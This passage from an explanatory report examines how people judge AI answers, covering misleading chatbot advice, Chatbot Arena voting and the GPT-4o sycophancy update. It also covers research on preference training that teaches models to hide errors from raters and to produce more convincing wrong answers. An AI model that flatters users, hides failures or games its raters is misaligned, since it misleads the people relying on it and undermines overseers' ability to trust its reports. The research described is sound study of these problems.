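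Two other experiments from 2026 looked at errors more directly. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), from Penn State University, describes one of them, a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar on false information from chatbots. The more conversational the chatbot was, the more likely users were to trust it, even when its information was, in the researchers' words, "ridiculously wrong". According to a Russian newspaper report, Век's *Ученые выяснили, как чат-боты заставляют верить ложным советам о здоровье* (2026), the experiment involved 477 adults and concerned health advice, and only about half of users checked the facts when given the chance.

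Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied people who searched for information with a chatbot and had fact-checking tools. A warm manner made them agree more often with the chatbot's incorrect answers. Whether they checked an answer depended mostly on the person. Some users always checked and others never did, so an average across participants can hide a group that will nearly always miss a wrong answer.

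In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) reversed the design by keeping the persuader the same and varying whether it argued for something true. They had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model instructed to argue for or against it. The models moved average belief substantially in both directions, with no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants rated the model that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative. However, arguments against the theory produced more of the large changes in belief, and a later correction undid the effect of the misleading conversations. The models were allowed to lie, and they became much less effective at promoting conspiracies when the researchers told them to use only accurate information.

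### Advice that was wrong by design

Raters can often avoid an error by admitting that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice makes people less likely to do this. Across five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could always decline to answer. Some had no AI, while others could ask for advice from Step 3.5 Flash, without being shown the model's name. The researchers chose minor details that online text rarely mentions, and the model got almost every question wrong.

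People without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions in the first experiment and 44% in the second, compared with 6% and 3% for people with access to AI. The second experiment used recorded wrong answers from the model instead of live ones, to rule out technical failures as the cause.

In three larger experiments, half of the participants earned $0.10 for each correct answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Participants had to ask for the advice in Studies 2 and 3, while in Study 4 it appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines.

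| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the unpaid part of Study 3, the advice lowered the share of questions answered correctly from 28% to 11%, so on at least 17% of questions it replaced an answer that would have been right. The share would not have fallen if the advice had only led people to answer questions they would otherwise have left blank. Wrong answers, which cover every question neither answered correctly nor declined, rose from 40% to 87% of all questions. The rest of that increase came from people who would have declined to answer.

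People with AI were also much more confident. In Study 2, participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100 after every question, and unpaid participants averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. Asking for these ratings may have encouraged people to guess, since participants in Study 2 declined to answer less often than those in the other experiments, even without AI.

Payment made people more careful, but not nearly careful enough. In Study 3, where a reminder of the payment rule appeared with every question, paid participants asked for advice on an average of 4.53 of the six questions, compared with 5.27 for unpaid participants. They also declined to answer more often and got more answers right. Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would increase declining by less when AI was available, but they found no significant evidence of this in any of the three studies. Under the payment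 rule, answering pays only if a person is more than 50% sure. The averages for paid participants in Study 3 imply a loss of about 3 cents over six questions without AI and about 36 cents with it.

These figures can't show how often AI misleads people in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions that the model would get wrong. A rough calculation with the unpaid figures from Study 3 shows how much this matters. Suppose that when the advice is right, people with AI answer correctly 90% of the time, decline 2% of the time and answer wrongly 8% of the time. Marcoccia and colleagues did not measure this, so the 90% is only an assumption. If the model is right on a share *q* of questions, then

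share answered correctly = 0.90 × *q* + 0.11 × (1 − *q*)

share answered wrongly = 0.08 × *q* + 0.87 × (1 − *q*)

Without AI, the shares were 28% and 40%. A model that was right on more than about 22% of these questions would therefore increase the number of correct answers. It would have to be right on about 60% to avoid also increasing the number of wrong answers, because people with AI hardly ever decline to answer. Between those two points, people would give more correct answers and more wrong ones. Current models may well be on the favourable side. When the researchers tried GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often correct on the others.

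Participants who followed the advice were not necessarily careless. Most people know AI models as systems that usually answer factual questions correctly, and nobody told these participants that this one would fail. Marcoccia and colleagues say nobody has tested whether people would decline to answer as rarely if the advice were usually right. In related experiments, Shaw and Nave (2026) varied the AI's accuracy without telling participants. According to Marcoccia and colleagues, people who consulted an AI that gave wrong answers became less accurate and more confident, and neither incentives nor time pressure eliminated the pattern. Those experiments did not measure whether people declined to answer.

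### When length and confidence are sensible cues

Someone who trusts a confident answer more than a hesitant one may be reasoning well. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time, and sounds confident in 80% of its correct answers but only 40% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 48 will be confident and correct, and 16 confident and wrong. A confident answer therefore has a 75% chance of being right (48 / 64), while a hesitant one has a 33% chance (12 / 36). A rater who knows nothing about the subject should use this information. If the model instead sounds confident in 80% of both its correct and wrong answers, confident and hesitant answers each have a 60% chance of being right, and the rater would be wrong to trust the confident ones more.

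Experiments that assign an answer's wording at random make the wording unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Participants who still respond to the wording may be applying a habit that works elsewhere. The same argument applies to length if models can give more detailed reasons on subjects where they are more accurate.

Steyvers and colleagues' data partly support this defence. They reanalysed their second experiment, keeping only the judgments where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" on an answer to which the model had given a low probability. In this selection, participants told correct answers from wrong ones better than the people who had read default explanations, so their sensitivity to wording was useful when the wording reflected the model's confidence. However, nobody used a system designed to match its wording to its confidence,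 and people's own answers to the questions did not improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't provide a better one.

The defence works only if people notice when a source's confidence is unreliable, and some evidence suggests they don't do this well enough. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* describes research in which people took too little account of what their advisers were like, and so gained less from advice than they could have. Joshua Zonca, one of the researchers, compares this to choosing between a show-off who is always certain and a cautious acquaintance who is often right. *Why we believe chatbots* calls trust miscalibrated when it depends on how polished an answer is rather than how accurate it is, and notes that some users trust chatbots too little.

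An experiment needs to measure two things to distinguish sensible use of a cue from error. The first is how often the cue goes with correct answers in the material people normally see. The second is how far the cue shifts people's judgments when correctness stays the same, measured separately for correct and wrong answers. If confident wording raises the chance that an answer is right from 60% to 75%, a rater who raises their estimate from 60% to 75% is using the cue properly, while one who raises it to 95% is relying on it too much.

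The separate results for correct and wrong answers matter because a change in presentation can make people more trusting or more suspicious of everything. A warning that made raters reject 20% more of all answers would lower their false positive rate without making them better at telling good answers from bad. In a study of 419 people, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) found that a warning about possible inaccuracies lowered accuracy ratings for false content but not for genuine content.

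Among the experiments on wording, Hosking and colleagues' comes closest to measuring both how style affects raters and how accurate the answers are. Assertive answers had about twice the error rate of hesitant ones, so raters who took assertiveness as a sign of accuracy had the relationship backwards. But the experiment used hidden instructions to make the models assertive. A model's tone might be a better guide to accuracy without such instructions, although ChatGPT's confident but wrong verdicts on Indian contract law suggest it is far from perfect. Users' votes on public chatbots come from more natural conversations and also show effects of style, but there is rarely an answer key to check the chatbots' answers against.

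## Votes and feedback from chatbots in public use

Public websites and apps collect far more judgments of AI answers than any laboratory, and the people judging ask their own questions. The best-known site is Chatbot Arena, which researchers launched in 2023. It later became LMArena, and a company called Arena now runs it. In June 2026, Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes and over 10 million monthly users.

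### From votes to a ranking

Voters on Chatbot Arena compare answers from two anonymous models. They can keep chatting with both before voting that the left answer is better, the right answer is better, the two are tied, or both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence the vote. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they asked for comparisons because it is hard to get a large crowd to score answers by one standard.

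The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, the formula that many reward models also use. It publishes the scores on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((score B − score A) / 400))

Suppose model A has 1,500 points and model B has 1,450. The exponent is −50/400, or −0.125, and 10^−0.125 is about 0.75. A should therefore win 1 / 1.75, or 57%, of the votes that pick a winner. If model C has 1,350 points, B should beat C 64% of the time and A should beat C 70% of the time, even if the site has never paired A with C. A program calculates the scores by finding the set of numbers that best predicts all the votes.

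A model can therefore top the ranking even if voters prefer the runner-up in four comparisons out of ten. Arena reports a "rank spread" next to each rank, which shows the best and worst ranks consistent with the statistical uncertainty in the scores. More votes narrow this range but don't correct a bias that most voters share.

These votes usually have no answer key. A vote can reflect tone, completeness or layout as well as correctness, so someone who picks the less accurate answer has not necessarily made a mistake. Voters also choose their own questions. Some test the models on subjects they know well and others ask because they don't know the answer, but a vote doesn't show which. Voting is also voluntary, and Chiang and colleagues expected most of their users to be hobbyists and researchers.

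### Agreement with people who checked the facts

Chiang and colleagues tested the quality of votes comparing GPT-4-Turbo with one of two weaker models. Graduate students judged the same answers without knowing which model wrote them, and spent three to five minutes on each comparison, checking facts with a search engine. Voters agreed with individual students 73% to 83% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 79% of the time on one pair of models and 90% on the other. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the gap to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors.

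Voters and students could agree often without judging individual answers well, because GPT-4-Turbo was much better than its opponents. Against Llama-2-13B, the weaker of the two, it won 81.2% of the time with voters and 89.4% with the first student. Two people choosing independently at those rates would agree about 75% of the time (0.812 × 0.894 + 0.188 × 0.106), slightly more than the actual 73%. The same calculation for the other three pairings of voters and students gives 67% to 73%, compared with actual agreement of 74% to 83%. The calculation ignores ties, but it suggests that much of the agreement came from everyone favouring the stronger model. Such agreement is enough to rank two very different models correctly, but it is weak evidence that a voter can tell which of two particular answers is right.

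### Holding style fixed

In August 2024 the site's researchers introduced style control, a way to estimate how models would rank if their answers looked alike. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe the method in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. They added four features of each answer to the regression that produces the scores: its length and its numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. In simplified form,

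log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + *c* × (difference in style)

where *c* measures how strongly a style feature goes with winning. For length, the difference is the gap between the two answers divided by their combined length. A 520-word answer barely differs from a 500-word one (20 / 1,020 = 0.02), but a 40-word answer differs a lot from a 20-word one (20 / 60 = 0.33).

Suppose A beats B 57% of the time (log-odds of 0.29) and A's answers are always twice as long as B's. The difference in length, divided by the combined length, is 1/3. If *c* is 0.87, length accounts for 0.87 × 1/3 = 0.29, which is A's whole lead, so the adjusted ranking ties the two models. The regression can estimate *c* because the difference in length varies between comparisons, including those between the same two models.

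After the adjustment for length and formatting, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place. Length had a much larger effect than the three formatting features.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later extended style control to emoji and emotional tone. In August 2025, LMArena returned to unadjusted scores for chatbots that search the web because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2025). Style control was the default view on the main text ranking in late October 2026, according to LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, a page that tracks the scores.

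Style control would make the ranking a better guide to accuracy if voters liked long, well-formatted answers only for their looks. But a longer answer may also win because it includes a step that the shorter one leaves out, and the adjustment then penalises the model for being thorough. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their data come from ordinary use, and they didn't vary length while keeping the content the same, as some laboratory experiments have tried to do.

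Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, tested whether rankings agree better with other measures of ability when adjusted for formatting, length and language. They analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. The adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the live site, style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to 1st and Mistral Medium from 2nd to 28th.

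They then compared the rankings with seven benchmarks that don't depend on votes, such as GPQA Diamond. The ranking adjusted only for formatting matched all seven slightly less closely than the raw ranking did. The differences were small enough to be due to chance, and the broadest benchmark didn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium. Style control may still remove a bias, but there is no good evidence yet that it makes the ranking a better measure of ability. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both versions side by side.

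### Comparing votes with accuracy

Two analyses from 2026 measured the accuracy of answers directly, although both relied on AI systems to do so. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, took 128,317 Arena comparisons from 2024 and 2025 and had a model called GLM 5.2 score every answer for factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They then estimated how accuracy and style affect the choice of a voter with average tastes:

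| Two answers that are otherwise alike | Voter picks the first |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 7 against a score of 3 | 73% |
| Longer by one standard deviation | 60% |
| Accuracy score of 10 against a score of 7 | 57% |
| With a table against without one | 54% |

Accuracy had the largest effect on votes, but mainly when an answer was badly wrong. Voters almost never picked an answer with a score of 0. They preferred a flawless answer to one with some errors only slightly more than half the time, and extra length could outweigh the difference. By these estimates, an answer with a score of 7 would beat a perfect answer about 52% of the time if it were one standard deviation longer.

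Fradkin and colleagues also estimate that 16% of voters give accuracy no weight. This figure depends on their assumption that nobody prefers inaccurate answers. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of voters mildly prefer inaccurate answers fits the data equally well.

The study's main weakness is its AI judge. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored a sample of the same answers, its scores fell in the same accuracy band (low, medium or high) as the original judge's in about 81% of cases. Small differences, such as 10 against 7, are the hardest to score reliably. Random scoring errors would make voters look less sensitive to accuracy than they are, so the 57% may be too low.

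In July 2026, Arena published its own check, which split answers from about 170,000 comparisons into more than 2 million claims and had AI agents search the web to estimate whether each was true. In ordinary chats, answers contained an average of five checkable claims, and the agents rated 87% of the claims true. If errors occurred independently, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one false claim (1 − 0.87^5 = 0.50). Errors probably cluster in some answers, which would make the real share lower, but voters must still often choose between two answers that are both partly wrong.

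Arena found only a weak positive correlation between how much voters liked a model and how factual it was. Voters generally preferred Anthropic's models, for instance, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more factual. This is compatible with Fradkin and colleagues' finding that accuracy matters more than anything else they measured, because accuracy varied mostly between answers from the same model. Differences between models' averages accounted for only 9% of the variation, so voters can vote against inaccurate answers from any model without ranking the most accurate models first.

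A weak correlation between votes and factual accuracy doesn't prove that voters are careless, because they may also value helpfulness and detail. A model could avoid false claims by making no claims at all, but few people would vote for it. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) calls the fact-checking "very pedantic" and notes that most people would prefer a helpful, detailed answer that is 90% true to a very short one that is entirely true. Arena now offers a ranking that weights factuality at 25% and votes at 75%, but users have to switch it on.

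### Citations that don't support the claim

Citations should help voters who don't know enough to judge an answer themselves, by letting them check the cited pages. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) set up *Search Arena*, a section of Chatbot Arena for models that search the web, to see whether voters reward good citations. They collected 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. Only about a fifth of the questions asked for a simple fact. The rest asked for things like analysis, recommendations or advice, for which an answer key would be hard to write.

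Answers with more citations won more often. To find out whether the quality of the citations mattered, Miroyan and colleagues used a language model to judge whether each cited page in about 800 conversations supported the claim, contradicted it or was irrelevant to it. They then added the number of citations of each kind to the regression, as Li and colleagues had done with style. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones 0.27, so an answer one unit ahead in either kind on the study's scale would beat an otherwise equal one about 57% of the time. Contradicting citations had no significant effect.

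Voters therefore seem to have rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones. Some irrelevant citations were hard to spot without reading the source closely, because the model might cite a page on a related subject or draw a conclusion that went slightly beyond the page. The simplest explanation is that most voters didn't open the links, but the study didn't record whether they did.

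This correlation doesn't prove that the citations themselves won votes. Models that search more widely may cite more pages of every kind and write better answers. Even so, if voters had checked the sources and cared about what they found, irrelevant citations should have correlated less with votes than supporting ones did. An experiment that added irrelevant links to some copies of the same answer would test whether the links themselves win votes.

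### Rising standards

People's willingness to approve an answer can also change while the models stay the same. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examined about 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that their developers had not altered. The share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs that voters judged often in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

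New voters with higher standards explain only part of the increase, because people who kept voting also became harsher. The study identified voters by internet address, though, which several people can share. Harder questions don't seem to explain the increase, since it also appeared on easy English prompts. Chen and colleagues think people got used to better models, but voters may also have learned to spot more flaws.

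Choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. An approval rate from 2023 therefore can't be compared with one from 2024, even for the same model. A ranking from pairwise votes largely avoids this problem, but it can't show whether the winning answer was good enough.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

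Errors in votes have larger effects when developers build models to win votes. In April 2025, Meta submitted to the site a version of Llama 4 that it had customised to appeal to voters. The site responded that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). Votes can also become training data, as in Wen and colleagues' experiments.

That same month, OpenAI trained a model on a simpler kind of feedback, the thumbs-up or thumbs-down that ChatGPT users can give an answer. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores answers during training with a mix of reward signals for things like correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. It added a signal based on users' thumbs ratings for an update to GPT-4o, which also included changes meant to improve the use of memory and fresher data.

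Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company says user feedback can favour agreeable answers and probably made the problem worse.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests, which looked good, and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI had no dedicated pre-release test for sycophancy. It released the update despite the testers' impressions because users had responded well.

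OpenAI began rolling out the GPT‑4o update on 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI recognised the problem by Sunday 27 April. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

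The A/B test was poorly suited to catching this problem. It measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and OpenAI had just added the same kind of feedback to the training. If users tend to reward agreement, a more agreeable model will do better in both training and the test. Users could have accurately reported that they liked the new version and still been worse off for its advice.

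OpenAI's account gives no figures for the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback or the A/B test, and the company changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the new signal contributed. OpenAI does say that a few testers had noticed something that didn't show up in users' ratings, and that it gave the ratings more weight when it decided on the release. It has since said that it will block a release over such concerns even when A/B tests look good.

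## Whether training on human ratings makes wrong answers more convincing

OpenAI's GPT-4o update was not a controlled test of training on ratings. Researchers can isolate the effect by training a model on ratings, or on a substitute for them, and having people judge its answers before and after. If people approve more answers after training, the model may be making fewer mistakes, its mistakes may have become harder to notice, or both.

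### How selection favours convincing mistakes

Preference training raises the reward model's score, which can differ both from the human rating it predicts and from correctness. If people can see that the score is wrong, the damage is limited. Wen and colleagues mention an earlier summarising system that learned to raise an automatic score by writing barely readable summaries, which any reader would reject. The faults of a reward model trained on human ratings can be harder to see, because the model learns raters' weaknesses along with their knowledge. An answer that exploits those weaknesses gets both a high score and people's approval.

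Suppose 50% of a model's answers are correct, 40% are obviously wrong and 10% are convincingly wrong. Raters approve 80% of the correct answers, 10% of the obviously wrong ones and 80% of the convincingly wrong ones. Developers keep only the approved answers and train the model to produce more like them. Out of 100 answers, they keep 40 correct ones (50 × 0.8), 4 obviously wrong ones (40 × 0.1) and 8 convincingly wrong ones (10 × 0.8). If the trained model gives answers in the same proportions, it is right 40 times in 52, or 77%. But convincing mistakes, which were a fifth of all mistakes (10 of 50), are now two thirds (8 of 12). Repeating the cycle with the same raters gives these rounded figures:

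| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds | After many rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50% | 77% | 82% | 83% |
| Obviously wrong answers | 40% | 8% | 1% | 0% |
| Convincingly wrong answers | 10% | 15% | 16% | 17% |
| Approval rate | 52% | 75% | 79% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 24% | 57% | 76% | 80% |
| Error rate | 22% | 28% | 30% | 30% |

The raters' habits don't change, but their false positive rate more than doubles after one round because training has removed most of the mistakes they were good at catching. Their error rate rises even though the answers improve. People who rely on approved answers are still better off, because the share of approved answers that are wrong falls from 23% before training to 18% after one round.

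Raters approve correct answers and convincing mistakes equally often, so selection leaves five correct answers for every convincing mistake, and the share of correct answers never exceeds 83%. Collecting more ratings of the same quality would not help. If raters slightly preferred convincing mistakes and approved 90% of them, the share of correct answers would rise for two rounds and then fall, and convincing mistakes would outnumber correct answers from the fourteenth round on.

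The model in this example only repeats kinds of answers it gave from the start. Actual preference training pushes a model towards whatever scores well, including answers it rarely gave before, so convincing mistakes could increase faster. They could also become rarer if the model learns to solve problems it used to get wrong. The outcome depends on whether the model can raise its score more easily by answering correctly or by making wrong answers look correct.

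### Raters who see only part of the work

*When Your AIs Deceive You* analyses the same problem mathematically for raters who can't see everything a model did. For example, an assistant might install software while the rater sees only a log file and has to guess what happened. The attempt's apparent value is then the average value of everything the rater thinks could have produced that log, which may differ from its true value. With enough ratings, ordinary preference training favours the behaviour with the highest apparent value on average.

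An attempt is overestimated by *G*obs − *G* if it looks better than it is, and underestimated by *G* − *G*obs if it looks worse. For any way of behaving,

average *G*obs − average *G* = average overestimation − average underestimation

If one behaviour is truly best and another looks best, and neither is best on both measures, then the one that looks best has a higher average *G*obs and a lower average *G*. The left side of the equation is therefore larger for it, so the right side must be larger too. This means that the rater overestimates this behaviour more than the truly best one, underestimates it less, or both.

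*When Your AIs Deceive You* calls the extra overestimation "deceptive inflation" and the other failure "overjustification", in which a model does worse work to show the rater how good its work is. A doctoral student does something similar by spending a whole weekly meeting on last week's results, leaving no time to plan the next steps.

The software example shows how training can reward deceptive inflation. Suppose a failed installation loses the user 4 points if the log contains the error message and 6 points if the assistant has hidden it, because the user won't know that anything needs fixing. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant hides errors, so only failures matter. When the log is silent, the rater thinks there is a probability *p* that the assistant hid a failure, and otherwise assumes that it never tried, which loses no points. The rater therefore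 estimates the loss from a silent log at 6*p* points, which is less than 4 whenever *p* is below two thirds. If *p* is one half, the estimated loss is 3 points, and training on that rater's judgments will teach the assistant to hide its errors.

More suspicion from raters would solve this problem but can cause another. Some programs leave no message when they install successfully. If a rater assumes that a missing message means the assistant did nothing, training can teach the assistant to fill the log with details nobody wants to read. The researchers trained simple agents on simulated ratings for both cases. In the hidden-error case, the agents switched to honest logging at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted.

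Developers could correct for raters seeing only part of what an assistant does if they knew what the raters saw and believed. In four small simulations, ordinary training never produced the best behaviour, while training that accounted for raters' beliefs produced it three times, once by luck. This second kind of training can fail because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was ready to hide errors, so developers can't tell from ratings how much the rater would mind if it was. Outside a simulation, developers also don't know raters' beliefs in this much detail.

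The theory covers raters who lack information. Raters who lack time or knowledge may affect training in similar ways, but the proof does not extend to them. Experiments with people have mostly tested raters who were short of time.

### Raters' accuracy before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested whether a model would become more misleading under what they considered standard preference training, without instructions to deceive. They ran three versions of the experiment on two tasks.

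In the reading task, Meta's LLaMA-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One version of the model used a reward model trained on 8,525 judgments of similar arguments, and the other used a general reward model trained on 38,716 comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

In the programming task, a version of DeepSeek-Coder-7B wrote solutions to algorithm problems. There were too few human ratings to train a reward model, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests in the answer key. They chose this rule to imitate their raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study. The rule's verdicts correlated at 0.59 with the raters' verdicts, close to the 0.63 correlation between raters.

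The 35 raters for the reading task were mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The 10 raters for the programming task were engineering and computer science students with experience in Python. They had ten minutes per answer and could run each program on their own tests. During a trial phase, the researchers had dismissed people who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model. They paid more for correct judgments (for example, $3 instead of $1.50 in the reading task). Raters judged answers to 250 questions per task without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training, and nobody saw the same question twice.

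| | Change in approval rate | Error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for the task | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Unlike in the selection example, the share of correct answers barely increased. The changes in the approval and error rates show where the additional approvals went. Approving one more wrong answer raises both rates, while approving one more correct answer raises the approval rate and lowers the error rate. If correctness had stayed exactly the same, then

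extra approvals of wrong answers = (rise in approval rate + rise in error rate) / 2

In the programming task, this calculation gives (14.3 + 14.4) / 2, or about 14 points, which is the whole rise in approval. In the reading task, it gives 8.4 of the 9.4 points with the general reward model. With the other reward model, it gives 10.8 points, but approval rose by only 6.0, so raters must also have approved fewer correct answers. Their error rate was 58.5%, higher than the 50% expected from random guessing, even though they could read the passage.

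These raters put at least as much effort into judging answers from the trained model as answers from the original model. In the reading task they used the full three minutes for both models. In the programming task they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for 71% and 76% of raters in the two versions of the reading task and for 90% in the programming task, so the effect did not come from just a few gullible people. Chance would rarely produce increases as consistent as those in the reading task (p = 0.003 in both versions), but the programming result, with only ten raters, is less certain (p = 0.049).

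In the reading task, both the original and the trained model invented evidence, but the original model's evidence was sometimes irrelevant or made no sense. The original model also sometimes began by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. The trained model's arguments were more consistent, and their flaws in reasoning were less obvious. Its wrong programs were more tangled and had fewer separate parts, so raters relied on running tests instead of following the logic. One program passed all four of a rater's tests but only 27% of the tests in the answer key. The trained model was also less likely to make the mistakes that raters looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

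A further comparison suggests that the flawed scores caused the rise in false positives. Wen and colleagues trained models directly on correctness and had people judge their answers to 160 of the questions. Correctness rose, and the false positive rate rose far less than before. In the reading task, this model's arguments were generally unconvincing because it hadn't been rewarded for arguing well, and raters often said they weren't sure.

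All these raters lacked time more than expertise. Anyone who reads English well could have answered the questions given an hour with the passage. The experiment therefore tests what happens when training exploits raters' lack of time. Training might exploit a lack of knowledge in much the same way, but no rater in this experiment judged an answer in a field they had not studied.

### The dispute over the reading task

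The reading task also had a problem not mentioned in the published description. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut passages from an average of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) to 482, so the model was trained on only the beginning of each passage. When GPT-4o compared the shortened passages with the full ones, it judged that about 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered.

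The reward models had even less information. They saw the question, the two options and the model's argument, but not the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it. If the model being trained can't find the right answer, it can learn little except how to argue for a guess. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their model learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

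They then fixed the version with the general reward model by giving both models the full passage, replacing LLaMA-2 with Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and having the model reason before choosing an answer. Accuracy rose to about 70%, whereas the original training had left it near 50%.

The researchers also tried the new model and instructions with the shortened passages. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the earlier pattern, in which the reward-model score rose while accuracy fell, did not return. The original result therefore depended on the model or its instructions as well as on the missing text.

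Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were part of the design. They wanted to simulate supervisors with limited information, since people with three minutes can't check a long article either. They added that popular training software often shortens texts, and that companies with smaller budgets than the leading developers may do the same. They had not told the model to deceive people or explicitly rewarded deception, but they accepted that people could disagree about whether the result was still "unintended".

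The reply defends the experiment as a demonstration but doesn't support the claim that the experiment used standard preference training. A hurried rater can still look up a name or a date in the passage, as the raters in this experiment could. The reward models could check nothing, so their scores were probably a much worse guide to correctness than scores learned from those raters. The rise of about 24 points in the false positive rate is therefore a poor estimate of what training does to a commercial chatbot.

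Chandna and colleagues showed that the repaired model got more answers right, but not whether its remaining mistakes were easier or harder to catch. They retrained only one of the three versions and did not ask people to judge its answers. In the selection example, correctness rises from 50% to 77% in one round while the false positive rate rises from 24% to 57%. The repaired model's improvement from about half to 70% correct could have had a similar side effect. To find out, researchers would have to show raters the model's mistakes from before and after training.

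The original result may also be more relevant to very hard questions than to ordinary ones. The model couldn't work out the answer, and the reward model scoring it couldn't recognise it. That setup is unrealistic for questions about a short story that both could read, but more realistic for questions that neither the model nor the raters can answer. The raters were misled even though they had the passage, and people judging these harder questions would have no equivalent to consult.

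### What remains of the programming result

The programming task had milder problems. The code shortened about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense style that raters found hard to follow. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain this model. They thought these faults might explain part of the effect but would have been somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of it.

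In this task, the model usually had the information it needed, and the score was related to correctness because a correct program passes every test. But an incorrect program could too easily score well. The researchers had based the score on the raters' own habits, so the model learned to pass the kind of check that raters would later use. It was not trained on the tests the raters wrote, so it must have learned something about simple tests in general.

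That is good evidence for the narrower claim that if training rewards a model for passing a weak check, people who rely on the same kind of check will miss more of its mistakes. Developers can avoid some of this by training on much larger sets of tests, but only where a program can run the tests. The evidence comes from one small model and ten raters. The score came from a rule that imitated human judgment, so even this experiment did not use actual human ratings to train a model to write programs.

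*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern on other tasks. After preference training, more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating, a 48% increase. On the Marketplace benchmark, the trained model also used more of all four kinds of misleading language the researchers counted: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with statements that are literally true). Misleading language and ratings increased together, but these results don't show that the language caused the higher ratings or that anyone believed something false because of it.

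### Training for answers that people can check

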